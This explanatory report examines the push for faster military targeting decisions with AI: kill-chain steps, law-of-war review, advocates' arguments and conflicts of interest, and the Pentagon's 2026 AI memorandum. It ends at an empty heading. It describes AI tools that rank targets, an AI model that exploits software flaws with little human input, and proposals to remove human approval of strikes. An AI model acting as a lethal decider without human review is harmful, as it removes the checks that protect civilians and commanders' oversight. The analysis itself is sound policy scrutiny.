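# Speed and deliberation in military decisions made with AI

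## What happens between finding a target and striking it?

Targeting means deciding what an armed force will attack, in what order and with which weapon. Intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders share this work, and modern sensors collect far more data than they can review. The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 so that machine-learning software could sort the drone video its analysts had no time to watch. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes the project as a supporting tool that flags possible targets and leaves people to decide what to do about them. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, grew out of that project, and US forces now use it to combine intelligence and manage targets. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and strategy, the platform ran Anthropic's language model Claude in the 2026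 war with Iran and helped to generate and rank targets at a pace that was inconceivable five years earlier.

Tools like this have strengthened the old argument that the side that decides faster wins, and the equally old worry about the harm haste can do. Both depend on which steps take up the time between finding a target and hitting it.

### Six steps and a loop

Soldiers call the sequence from detecting a target to damaging it the kill chain. US forces usually divide it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, which is also the title of an appendix in the US Army's targeting manual, *ATP 3-60*.

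Suppose a missile launcher has moved into an orchard outside a village. A satellite detects a metal object that was not there the day before (find). A drone goes to look, and analysts work out what the object is and exactly where it is (fix). The drone then follows the launcher so that the search does not have to start again if it drives off (track). The staff choose a weapon and an aim point, estimate what else the blast would hit, check the restrictions in force and submit the strike to someone with the authority to approve it (target). An aircraft attacks the launcher (engage). Analysts then examine the wreckage to learn whether the launcher is out of action, whether it needs a second strike and who else the first one hurt (assess).

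The OODA loop is more general than the kill chain. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described a decision-maker who observes, orients (makes sense of what he has observed), decides and acts, then starts again because the action has changed what there is to observe. The steps of the kill chain match this loop only loosely. Finding, fixing and tracking are roughly observation and orientation, the "target" step is mostly decision, engagement is action, and assessment leads back to observation. But Boyd's decision-maker faces an opponent who is running his own loop, while the kill chain treats the other side only as a target. Boyd's admirers conclude that the side with the quicker loop wins, but one can accept his description without accepting that claim.

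*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), by Wood, Robbins and colleagues, places decision-support systems mainly in the loop's observe and orient phases, where they sift raw intelligence and build a picture from scattered data. The same systems can also generate and rank courses of action in the decide phase. Armed forces have used decision-support systems since the 1970s. The early ones were elaborate decision trees that programmers wrote by hand, and machine learning has since replaced much of that logic with patterns learned from data.

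### Who can stop the strike

Most of the chain is the technical work of seeing, locating and hitting a target. The deliberative review consists of the checks on identity, civilian harm, law and policy made throughout the chain by people who can refuse or delay the strike.

Positive identification, the judgement that the object in the orchard is a launcher and not a lorry carrying irrigation pipe, comes early. Forces differ on when somebody must make it. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy maintained that identification is part of executing a mission only when the target is fleeting, and that it then falls in the "fix" step. On that view, staff should identify a planned target well before any aircraft takes off.

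The staff also compare the location with the no-strike list, which records places and things the force has ruled out as targets. According to another reservation in the same NATO document, a listing can be based on treaties or the law of armed conflict, but also on alliance policy or the rules of engagement. Striking a listed object may therefore be a crime or a breach of instructions.

The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian deaths and damage that a particular weapon would cause at a particular place and hour. The staff can still change the estimate by using a smaller bomb, striking from a different angle or waiting until nearby fruit-pickers go home, though some of these changes take time.

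Lawyers and policy advisers then review the proposed strike as a whole. In the American system, the staff judge advocate, a military lawyer, advises the commander on international and domestic law, agreements with host nations and the rules of engagement. British doctrine separates legal advice from policy advice. According to War on the Rocks, the legal adviser considers whether the strike could comply with international law, and the policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead.

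The essay's example shows how much the answers can differ. Intelligence has located a senior enemy commander in a compound. His identity is certain and the expected civilian harm falls within the legal limits, so the lawyer has no objection. But the compound stands near a major cultural site, and the commander is in contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire through a back channel that took months to set up. Killing him would almost certainly end the talks. Then he gets ready to leave, and nobody knows where he is going. No legal rule settles what to do, and the adviser who wants to consider the ceasefire has to do it before the commander reaches his car.

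The decision belongs to the approval authority, the person or rank empowered to authorise that strike. A commander can overrule advisers. Under US doctrine, the commander of a joint force may delegate the validation of targets and the approval of target lists, so the level of delegation affects how long approval takes. If a colonel in the operations room can approve the orchard strike, it may go ahead while the drone is still overhead, but if only a general in another country can approve it, someone has to reach and brief him first.

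### What the law asks for, and how long it takes

Commanders may change many of these arrangements, but some legal duties bind them whatever procedures they use. The main text setting out these duties is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Its rule of distinction allows attackers to target only military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

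Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm, and must refrain from an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Even after approval, the attackers must cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law and requires its own targeting to comply with the law of war.

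Article 57 sets no minimum time for checking a target. It requires what is "feasible", which Britain, when it ratified, took to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, including military considerations. An infantry company under rocket fire from that orchard therefore has to do less checking than a staff preparing next week's strikes. Advocates of speed can point out that the law already allows for urgency, but critics can answer that the urgency has to be real, and that it is hard to call a second look infeasible if the launcher was going nowhere and the staff hurried only to keep up the tempo of the campaign.

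### Planned targets and fleeting ones

The time reviewers have depends mainly on when the target was found. In *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out a targeting cycle of six phases, distinct from the six steps of the kill chain. The commander issues objectives and guidance; staffs develop and prioritise targets; they match weapons to the targets; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out missions; and analysts assess the results. The phases can overlap, and the Joint Chiefs warn against treating them as a rigid sequence.

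Deliberate targeting runs through the whole cycle. It produces targets that the force knows exist and has already planned to engage. It can begin long before any war, since US regional commands keep databases of targets for their contingency plans. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that nobody anticipated or that nobody selected in the current cycle. It is part of current operations, which the Joint Chiefs describe as "usually the current 24-hour execution period". They list its steps as find, fix, track, target and engage, all within the fifth phase of the cycle.

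The launcher in the orchard could be a deliberate or a dynamic target. If analysts had watched it for two weeks, the pilot would set out with a folder containing the identification, damage estimate and legal advice that others had already prepared. If it arrived this morning, the same checks would have to fit into the rest of the day, or into the ten minutes before it fires. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* replaced the clearer terms "planned" and "immediate" with "deliberate" and "dynamic", which can give the false impression that nobody deliberates over a dynamic target. Deliberate targeting has its own weakness, because the information in a folder can go out of date. A building that was a headquarters when the lawyer saw the file may be a shelter by the time the bomb arrives.

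Public doctrine gives no detail beyond the 24-hour figure. The services' joint manual, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution. The 2018 edition of the general doctrine is also out of date. Bloomberg reported in June 2026, in an article NDTV reprinted as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the Pentagon had approved a revision in April without announcing it. In the revision's chapter on the future of targeting, the drafters foresee a move from systems in which a person initiates an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

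### Software that proposes, weapons that select

That forecast blurs an important distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system sorts data, proposes targets or drafts options, and a person decides. An autonomous weapon, in the Pentagon's 2012 definition as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Such weapons have existed for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Patriot air-defence system, all of which can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human firing each shot.

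Automated weapons and decision-support systems raise different questions about time. Phalanx exists because a missile closing on a ship may leave no time for a person to decide. That is a sound reason to automate a ship's last defence, but it has little bearing on a list of buildings that a staff plans to bomb tomorrow. Wood and colleagues point out that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another, and the same is true of justifications. Decision support always keeps a person in the chain, but that person may lack the time or independence to do more than agree.

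The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule on the subject, in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms with a crew or a remote pilot. Designers must build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to an official Department of Defense account, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before deployment, unless it meets specific exemptions.

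The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and "appropriate" does not mean that a person must approve every shot. Campaigners who want "meaningful human control" consider it far too weak. For decisions made with AI, the larger gap may be its scope. On an ordinary reading, a platform that suggests a target but leaves the weapon to someone else is not a weapon system, so the directive protects human judgement over the weapon but not over the target list. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing that gap by treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

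The directive may be about to change, or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what would offset the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline fell in early September, and no published report of a new version could be found by early December. But the doctrine revision in April was also unannounced, so the lack of a report is only weak evidence that the directive has not changed.

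### Three meanings of speed

Gallego's list points to a confusion throughout the debate between three kinds of speed. Fielding speed is how fast a force buys, tests and starts using AI tools. Analysis speed is how fast data become a proposed target or plan. Approval speed is how fast people review and authorise a proposed strike. An official who calls for "speed" may mean any of these, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

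Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones concerns fielding. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main orders, including a ten-day goal for the legal review of a counter-drone weapon and a ban on repeating safety reviews that another office has already done. In this legal review, a lawyer examines a type of weapon before anybody uses it, which is separate from a lawyer's review of a proposed strike. The department stated that the memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. The tool in Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, is for analysis. If it works as its backers hope, options will arrive sooner, and the officer who must choose among them can take as long as before.

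The three speeds are distinct, but they affect one another. Faster analysis puts pressure on approval to speed up, even if nobody orders it. If one lawyer and one approving officer review twenty proposed strikes in a ten-hour shift, they have half an hour for each. If better software sends them two hundred and the staff stays the same size, they have three minutes for each, unless they let the queue grow.

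## Who argues that military decisions must be faster, and what is their case?

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, summarised the case in a speech to the Air & Space Forces Association on 16 September 2026. In future wars, he said, "advantage will go to the side who can see first", and who can then understand, decide and act first. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he also asked industry for shorter lead times, because "we cannot buy time". He was asking for all three kinds of speed: faster analysis to understand first, faster approval to decide first, and shorter lead times for faster fielding. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review takes much the same view.

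Caine's examples are good reasons to want military AI, but they don't help much in deciding how long a commander should take to approve a strike. When an Apache helicopter crashed near Oman on 8 June, American forces used AI to combine large amounts of data into a picture of the sea, and unmanned vessels helped rescue the two crew members. In Ukraine, some drones use computer vision to keep heading for a target after jamming cuts their link.

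### From night raids to "hyperwar"

The case for faster decisions predates AI tools. Stanley McChrystal led the US special operations task force in Iraq, and in *My Share of the Task* (2013) and *Team of Teams* (2015) he describes how it went from 18 raids in August 2004 to about 300 a month two years later. He did this mostly by reorganising people. Analysts, drone crews and raiding parties shared what they knew every day, and officers well below McChrystal could approve operations that had once needed his approval. A team that found a phone in one house could use it to raid another the same night, before the insurgents knew what they had lost. McChrystal expected the quicker decisions to be a little worse, but he writes that they turned out better. He was judging his own command, though, and the number of raids does not measure how many hit the right house. A raiding party can also correct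 some mistakes at the door, which is not possible with a bomb.

Robert Work, deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, applied similar thinking to war against a major power. The United States had made up for the Soviet Union's larger forces with nuclear weapons, and later with stealth and precision weapons. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons of their own, so Work looked for a new advantage in AI and autonomy, a strategy called the Third Offset. He mostly wanted machines to help people decide, but he saw a place for automatic responses to cyber attacks, electronic warfare and incoming missiles, where people react too slowly. In April 2017 he signed the memorandum that set up Project Maven.

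That same year John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, went much further. In "On Hyperwar", an article for the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, they described conflict in which people play almost no part in the OODA loop, so each cycle takes almost no time. *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from their later book, explains how this would work. People decide slowly, attend to few things at once and get tired. Software does not tire, and an army can copy it cheaply, so it could make a practically unlimited number of decisions. A commander could bring many small drones together at one point, attack before the enemy reinforces it, and scatter them again. A small force that could do this repeatedly would beat a much larger one piece by piece.

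Military planners predict who would win a fight by comparing the strength of the two sides, a calculation called "correlation of forces." In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain proposes dividing the battlefield into cells, repeating the calculation for every cell within a fixed span of time, and having software search for the plan that does the most damage at the least cost. A hypersonic missile can reach many cells in that time and a tank only a few, so the results keep changing, and no human staff could keep up with thousands of them. But the method assumes that sensors can show what is in each cell, which is often what a commander knows least about.

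Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote the best-known book on the subject, *The Kill Chain* (2020). He reduces the kill chain to understanding, deciding and acting. One of his main complaints is that American aircraft, ships and ground units cannot easily pass data to one another, so people have to transfer it between systems by hand. Fixing this would save time without giving anyone less time to decide.

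Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with Work as his deputy. In their March 2021 report, the commissioners argued that people could not defend themselves against AI-guided cyber attacks, drone swarms and missiles without machines of their own, and that the armed forces should be ready for AI by 2025. They opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons but wanted the president to affirm that only a human could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

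These writers and the retired commanders who have since joined them make five arguments. The arguments need separate treatment because someone can accept one and reject another, and because they do not all support the same kind of speed.

### More data than anyone can read

Joseph Votel, the army general who ran US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI to select targets. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, he recalls that his staff collected a huge amount of information on terrorist groups but left much of it "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. His argument is that sensors collect more than people can read, that some of the unread material would change a commander's decision, and that software can find it sooner, so commanders who don't use the software know less than they could when they decide.

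Nobody seriously disputes that there is too much intelligence to read. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment recalled a figure of something like a million phone calls a day in Israel's case. It is harder to know how much of the unread material matters. Stephen Townsend, a retired general who led US Africa Command, uses Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 as his example in a February 2024 opinion piece for C4ISRNET, a defence-technology outlet. He argues that Israeli intelligence had picked up some of the signs, but that decision-makers lacked the context to connect them, which AI could have supplied. He concedes that the reasons for the failure were still unknown when he wrote. If Israeli officials had the signs and did not believe them, they might also have disbelieved any further signs that faster sorting turned up.

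The argument supports faster analysis but not faster approval. It may even justify slower approval, since an officer who receives more relevant facts about a target has more to consider.

### Targets that leave

Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency and the first head of US Cyber Command, told a story about Iraq at a conference on 29 October 2026. According to MeriTalk (2026), intercepted intelligence was taking 16 hours to reach the people who needed it to locate a target. Alexander brought those people together with engineers, and together they built a system that cut the delay to about one minute.

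The reasoning behind the story is that a wanted man stays in one place for a limited time, and knowing where he is becomes useless once he leaves. So a force that acts sooner after locating someone will catch people it would otherwise have missed.

How much speed helps depends on how long targets stay in place. Suppose, for illustration, that a suspect stays four hours on average and is as likely to leave in one minute as in the next. The chance that he is still there is over 99 per cent after one minute and 2 per cent after 16 hours. Cutting the minute to a second would raise the chance by less than half a percentage point, while adding half an hour of review would lower it by about 12 points. Making sure who he is may or may not justify that reduction, depending on the suspect and on who lives next door. If the target were a launcher that drives off after ten minutes, the same half-hour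 would leave almost no chance that it was still there.

Alexander's 16 hours were spent delivering intelligence, and he does not describe anyone shortening the review of a strike. He credits people who redesigned a process, years before the current AI tools existed. His story is strong evidence that armed forces waste time before a decision, but it has little bearing on how long the decision itself should take.

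### Attacks faster than a person can react

The argument for Phalanx and similar defences is that a machine has to respond if an attack will land before a person can understand it. Few critics of military AI reject this argument. War on the Rocks notes that automated air defences complete engagements without a person, but only within narrow limits that a person has set.

Extending the argument from defence to war in general is controversial. In C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain starts with missile defence, where he expects AI in the attackers' guidance systems to upset every estimate of how many missiles a defender can stop. He then predicts an OODA loop so tight that keeping people in it would be almost impossible "in most places". That follows only if the enemy can make most battlefield decisions as urgent as those made in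 the last seconds before a missile hits.

### The cyber case in numbers

Advocates of faster decisions have the most evidence on cyber attacks. The fullest recent version of their argument is a May 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet. Searches did not turn up the author's name, so any commercial ties are unknown.

The author argues that AI can cut the time needed for observation and orientation almost to nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An opponent who lets software decide as well would be faster by orders of magnitude. The author begins with cyber operations because mistakes there usually compromise a network rather than destroy a building. Software now finds a flaw in a program, proposes a patch and sends it to a person for review. An attacker's software may find the same flaw and exploit it within minutes. The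 author concludes that in some settings the review that seemed prudent in 2020 "is the step that ensures we lose", because the defender loses when the attack is faster than the review.

AI can already do much of the work in a cyberattack. The author cites Anthropic's account of its Mythos model, which can find and exploit unknown flaws with minimal or no human input, and Google's Big Sleep, which found an unknown flaw in the widely used database software SQLite in 2024. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes an attack in which AI did the reconnaissance, found the flaws and stole the credentials, while people stepped in at only a few points.

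For the pace of the change, the author relies on the Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created. Its central measure is the time to exploit, which is the delay between the publication of a flaw and its first known exploit. These are some of the yearly figures on the Zero Day Clock:

| Year | Mean delay (days) | Median delay (days) | Share exploited by the day of disclosure | Flaws counted |
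|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 830 | 771 | 19% | 273 |
| 2021 | 304 | 68 | 31% | 486 |
| 2024 | 53 | 0.5 | 48% | 620 |
| 2025 | 21 | 0 | 54% | 483 |
| 2026 | 2.4 | 0 | 68% | 44 |

According to the Cipher Brief essay, the mean fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. Its author expects the mean to fall below one hour later in 2026 and below one minute by 2028. The table matches the milestones for a year, a month and a week, but its 2026 mean is 2.4 days. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* puts the mean at just over a day and the one-hour mark in 2027. The Zero Day Clock updates its figures, so these are probably readings from different weeks. A mean that varies this much between readings is a weak basis for a forecast, and the table's 2026 figure comes from only 44 flaws.

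The trend has deeper problems. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) says that the site does not define its terms properly, and that in 2018 almost nobody kept track of which flaws attackers were using. An attack that nobody recorded at the time cannot shorten the delay for that year, so the early figures may be far too long. The latest figures are probably too short, because the site appears to group flaws by the year of their disclosure. If it does, a table drawn up in spring 2026 could not show a two-year delay for a flaw published that January, and it misses slow cases that have not happened yet. The tracker also leaves out flaws not known to have been exploited, so it gives no typical time for flaws in general.

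Independent data show the same trend, though it looks less dramatic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports the security company VulnCheck's finding that attackers used almost 30 per cent of exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, up from 24 per cent. VulnCheck counts flaws by when somebody first saw them exploited, so its figures include older flaws, which may explain part of the gap. Its researcher Patrick Garrity adds that vendors sometimes announce a flaw before it enters the official catalogue, so some attacks only appear to come before disclosure. The Zero Day Clock takes its dates from a similar catalogue.

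The Zero Day Clock extrapolates using an exponential decay curve, in which the delay shrinks by the same proportion every year. The yearly means in the table halve about every eleven months between 2018 and 2026, and at that rate the mean would not reach one hour until about 2031. The medians up to 2024 halve about every seven months, so the median would reach one hour in 2026. The forecast is weak evidence because it shifts by five years depending on which average is used. Defenders still probably have much less time than they had in 2018.

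Even if the figures were exact, they would not quite support the author's conclusion. When attackers exploit a flaw before anybody discloses it, there is usually no patch awaiting approval. The remedy is to find the flaw earlier, as Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, argues in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. He says that whoever uses AI to secure its systems before others attack them gains a large but temporary advantage, and that the Pentagon needs no wake-up call about AI but does need "to get out of bed". This is a case for fielding AI quickly. The long delays in offensive operations are organisational too. A War on the Rocks article on US Cyber Command finds that operations which could help in a crisis within hours take weeks or months, because the command inherited its habits from an intelligence agency built for patient work.

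The author does not apply the conclusion about patches directly to strikes, because an administrator can usually reverse a bad patch on an isolated system, but nobody can reverse a lethal strike. The essay therefore ends by calling for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones and contained effects from uncontained ones. The author also challenges supporters of human review, arguing that repeating the software's work defeats much of the purpose of using it, but that a review loses much of its own purpose if it doesn't repeat that work. However, an officer can look up whether a building is on the no-strike list, or ask when somebody last saw who was inside, without repeating the analysis of every intercept that led to the building. The author is right that such checks take some time, and that a reviewer without that time adds delay but no safety.

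### Opponents who drop the human check

Ross Coffman, a retired general who was deputy head of US Army Futures Command, says that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to take people out of the decision. The argument is that waiting for a person lengthens the decision cycle and the side with the shorter cycle wins, so a country that keeps the human check when its adversary does not is choosing to lose. The Cipher Brief's author makes the same argument more cautiously, writing that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling".

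Allen also urges US leaders to move quickly through the OODA loop, above all when a new technology appears, arguing that this pressure leads to the opponent's "moral collapse". His argument appears in the official summary of a talk he gave with Husain, *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021). He warns that a country that lags will decide more slowly, suffer more surprises and hit its targets less accurately. The summary cites history in support but gives no specific cases.

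This argument depends on what rivals are really doing, which this report examines later. It also leaves out the quality of the decisions. A shorter decision cycle is an advantage if the decisions are nearly as good as the enemy's, but if they are much worse, the force makes its mistakes sooner. Coffman's example for Task & Purpose is a weapon that fires when its sensor detects movement. In the same article, Dean Korsak, a retired air force officer, compares autonomous weapons with land mines, which cannot tell friend from foe once laid. A mine has the shortest decision cycle of any weapon, but no army has concluded from this that mines make better decisions than soldiers.

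### Strikes that spare bystanders

Husain also makes a humanitarian case. A soldier or pilot in danger may fire early to protect himself, and his commanders write procedures that allow for it. A machine has no life to protect, so its owners can order it to take greater risks before it attacks. Husain imagines a swarm of small drones that looks for one terrorist commander, confirms he is there and kills him with a charge too small to harm the people around him. If such attacks replace larger bombs, fewer bystanders will die.

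Husain presented this as a prediction in 2017. It is also an argument more for precision than for speed, because the drones in his example spare people by coming close and confirming who is there, both of which take time. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, made the opposite point at the Council on Foreign Relations. She thinks that as targeting becomes faster and more dynamic, it becomes harder to follow two of its principles, which are to be certain of who the target is and to consider the collateral damage.

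The total number of civilian deaths matters as well as the average per strike. If better information cut the average from two deaths to 0.5, but also let a force carry out 1,000 strikes instead of 100, total deaths would rise from 200 to 500. An advocate can reply that the additional strikes may end the war sooner. That may be true in some wars, but the argument then depends on the course of the war rather than the care taken in each strike.

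### Who employs the advocates

Many of these speakers hold positions with companies that sell what they recommend. Townsend sits on the federal advisory board of Primer, an AI company, according to a note at the end of his C4ISRNET article. In the article, he advises the Pentagon to adopt commercial AI tools that intelligence agencies and special forces already use. If those tools include Primer's products, the company stands to gain.

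Allen joined SparkCognition's board in June 2016 (WashingtonExec, 2016), about a year before he and its chief executive published "On Hyperwar". Work joined its advisory board in July 2019 (Censer, 2019, *SparkCognition names Work to advisory board*), while he was helping to lead the national commission. Allen, Work and Husain later became directors of the company's subsidiary for government customers (GovConWire, *SparkCognition Launches Government-Focused AI Subsidiary With DoD Vets as Board Members*). Allen is also a strategic adviser to Microsoft (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *John Rutherford Allen*). Brose went to work for Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Alexander told his story about Iraq at an event held by the data company Cloudera.

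The arguments may still be right, and some of the speakers formed their views while serving in the military, long before they had anything to sell. Their commercial interest matters most where a claim rests on the speaker's word. For example, Husain writes that "AI eventually wins" against human pilots, and part of his evidence is his own company's testing.

### Who would let the machine decide

The advocates agree that analysis should be faster. They disagree about whether a person should still approve strikes, and most of the commanders think one should. David Deptula, the retired air force general who was the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. His standard is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Votel describes AI as a way to get through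 the data. Alexander expects engineers to eliminate AI's invented answers in time, but he thinks bad data will always be a problem. He thinks the best safeguard is a trained person who says "Let me check that".

Townsend is harder to classify. He writes that AI is "not about replacing our analysts and decision makers", but also that the next step after faster observation and orientation is faster decision and action. He wants leaders to act again before the adversary has responded to their first action. Under this plan, a person still makes the decisions but has to make them at the pace of the campaign. Alexander's trained checker and the decision maker in Townsend's continuous cycle may both be humans in the loop, but they would have very different amounts of time.

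Husain and Allen would delegate the most. In their book, people give broad instructions and machines make thousands of individual decisions with no further input. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, similarly proposes moving the person from inside the decision cycle to supervising it. Yet even Husain leaves the choice to start a war to people, and in 2017 he thought that pulling the trigger might still require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in peacetime and in small conflicts. He warned that reducing human control too far too soon would put safety at risk, but that keeping too much would leave American forces vulnerable to faster opponents.

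The Cipher Brief essay supports delegating decisions to autonomous systems only where tests have shown they can be trusted, and acknowledges that this evidence does not exist for most of the systems now entering service or under discussion. Collecting it requires testing under realistic conditions and against people who try to make the system fail. Although the essay is about the danger of being slow, it insists that an adversary's speed does not justify skipping this work.

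## What have governments ordered in the name of speed?

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a six-page memorandum on the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wants an "AI-first" force, describes military AI as a race that will continue for the foreseeable future, and concludes that "speed wins". The memorandum acts on the advocates' argument by setting deadlines, nearly all of which concern how quickly the military fields AI. The public text does not change who may approve a strike or how long the review may take, but a classified annex covers further projects.

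### A mandate for dominance

Hegseth opens with Executive Order 14179, signed by President Trump in January 2025, which makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI. The White House's AI Action Plan followed that July. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) traces the strategy to that plan and to an April 2025 order on faster defence purchasing. Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy. One section moved the department from managing purchases programme by programme to managing them in portfolios, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

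Hegseth issued two companion memoranda on the same day. One orders a rebuild of the department's data platform so that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, can draw on it. The other names the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, as the department's only chief technology officer.

### The clauses, sorted by kind of speed

Hegseth does not separate fielding, analysis and approval, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

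| Clause | Deadline or measure | Kind of speed |
|---|---|---|
| "Speed wins" | Monthly reports on deployment velocity and operational cycle time | Fielding, perhaps approval |
| Newest models | In use within 30 days of public release | Fielding |
| "Blockers", including testing | Monthly Barrier Removal Board | Fielding |
| Data access | Refusals justified within seven days | Fielding and analysis |
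| Agent Network | First demonstration within six months | Analysis, perhaps approval |
| "Any lawful use" | In contracts for AI services within 180 days | Fielding |

Under the "speed wins" clause, the department's chief digital and AI office must devise measures of "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle time" for seven priority projects. Deployment velocity is fielding speed, but the meaning of cycle time is less clear. If it means the time between a soldier's complaint about the software and the next update, it is fielding speed too. If it means the time from finding a target to hitting it, every minute of legal review counts against the project, and an hour a lawyer spends reading a file counts the same as an hour lost waiting for it. Hegseth also orders measures of usage and "mission impact", and future funding will depend mainly on these. He names no measure of wrong targets or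 civilian harm. Officials could count those under mission impact, but the memorandum does not require them to.

In the same clause, Hegseth tells the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system does what its makers and users intend. In an office, it can also mean getting everybody to agree before anyone acts, and either meaning fits the sentence. He could be saying that waiting for everybody to agree is riskier than acting without full agreement, or that a tool that sometimes does the wrong thing is better than one that arrives late. The second claim may be true of a program that summarises e-mails but false of one that ranks targets, and he does not estimate either risk.

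The 30-day rule for new models is also a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Hegseth's reason is that commercial models change so quickly that a year of testing would end with the approval of a model its maker had already replaced. That is true, but a delay does less harm than it suggests, because troops can keep using the previous model during testing. If a company releases a new model every two months and testing takes seven weeks, troops have each model for less than two weeks before the next one comes out, but they lose only the improvement from one model to the next. For a targeting tool, that improvement may not justify seven weeks of unknown faults. The rule doesn't distinguish between targeting tools and less dangerous uses, and a supplier that wants to take longer over a dangerous use puts its contract at risk.

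### What the Barrier Removal Board may waive

The "blockers" Hegseth lists for removal include obstacles to data sharing, authorisations to operate (the formal permission to run a system on the department's networks), testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. Some of this is routine administration. For example, once one office has checked a program's security, another gains little by repeating the check. The seven-day limit for justifying a refusal to share data addresses part of Brose's complaint about systems that cannot exchange data.

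Testing does not belong on this list because a test, unlike a late contract, can show that a tool mistakes lorries for launchers. There are good reasons to make tests faster, but Hegseth goes further and includes testing among the things that a board can waive.

The Barrier Removal Board, which Michael's office runs, meets monthly and may waive any "non-statutory" requirement, meaning any rule that Congress has not put into law. It cannot release the United States from the law of war. But many of the department's checks are only policy, including Directive 3000.09, which sets out the senior review of autonomous weapons. Read literally, the clause that gives the Board its waiver power could let it waive that review. Hegseth aimed the clause at rules that slow experimentation and fielding, and he does not say whether he meant it to cover that review.

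### Agents in the kill chain

Most of the seven priority projects have little to do with approving strikes. GenAI.mil gives commercial models to three million staff, and Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons "in hours not years". The exception is Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

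In planning, an agent might draft ten ways to move a brigade, and the staff could spend a day looking for flaws in them. Kill chain execution includes one person approving a strike and another releasing the weapon. "Decision support" implies that a person still decides, but an agent that carries work from one step to the next saves the most time when nobody stops it between steps. Agent Network is therefore the project most likely to create pressure for faster approvals, even though the memorandum contains no rule about approval.

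Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use", and the department must choose models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Officers can then put a model to a new use without first consulting the supplier's terms, which speeds up fielding but removes an outside check. Holland & Knight warn contractors that the "any lawful use" clause may conflict with the safety limits common in commercial AI. The clause also covers some very hurried uses, since Article 57 sets no minimum time for checking a target.

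### Is delay an operational risk?

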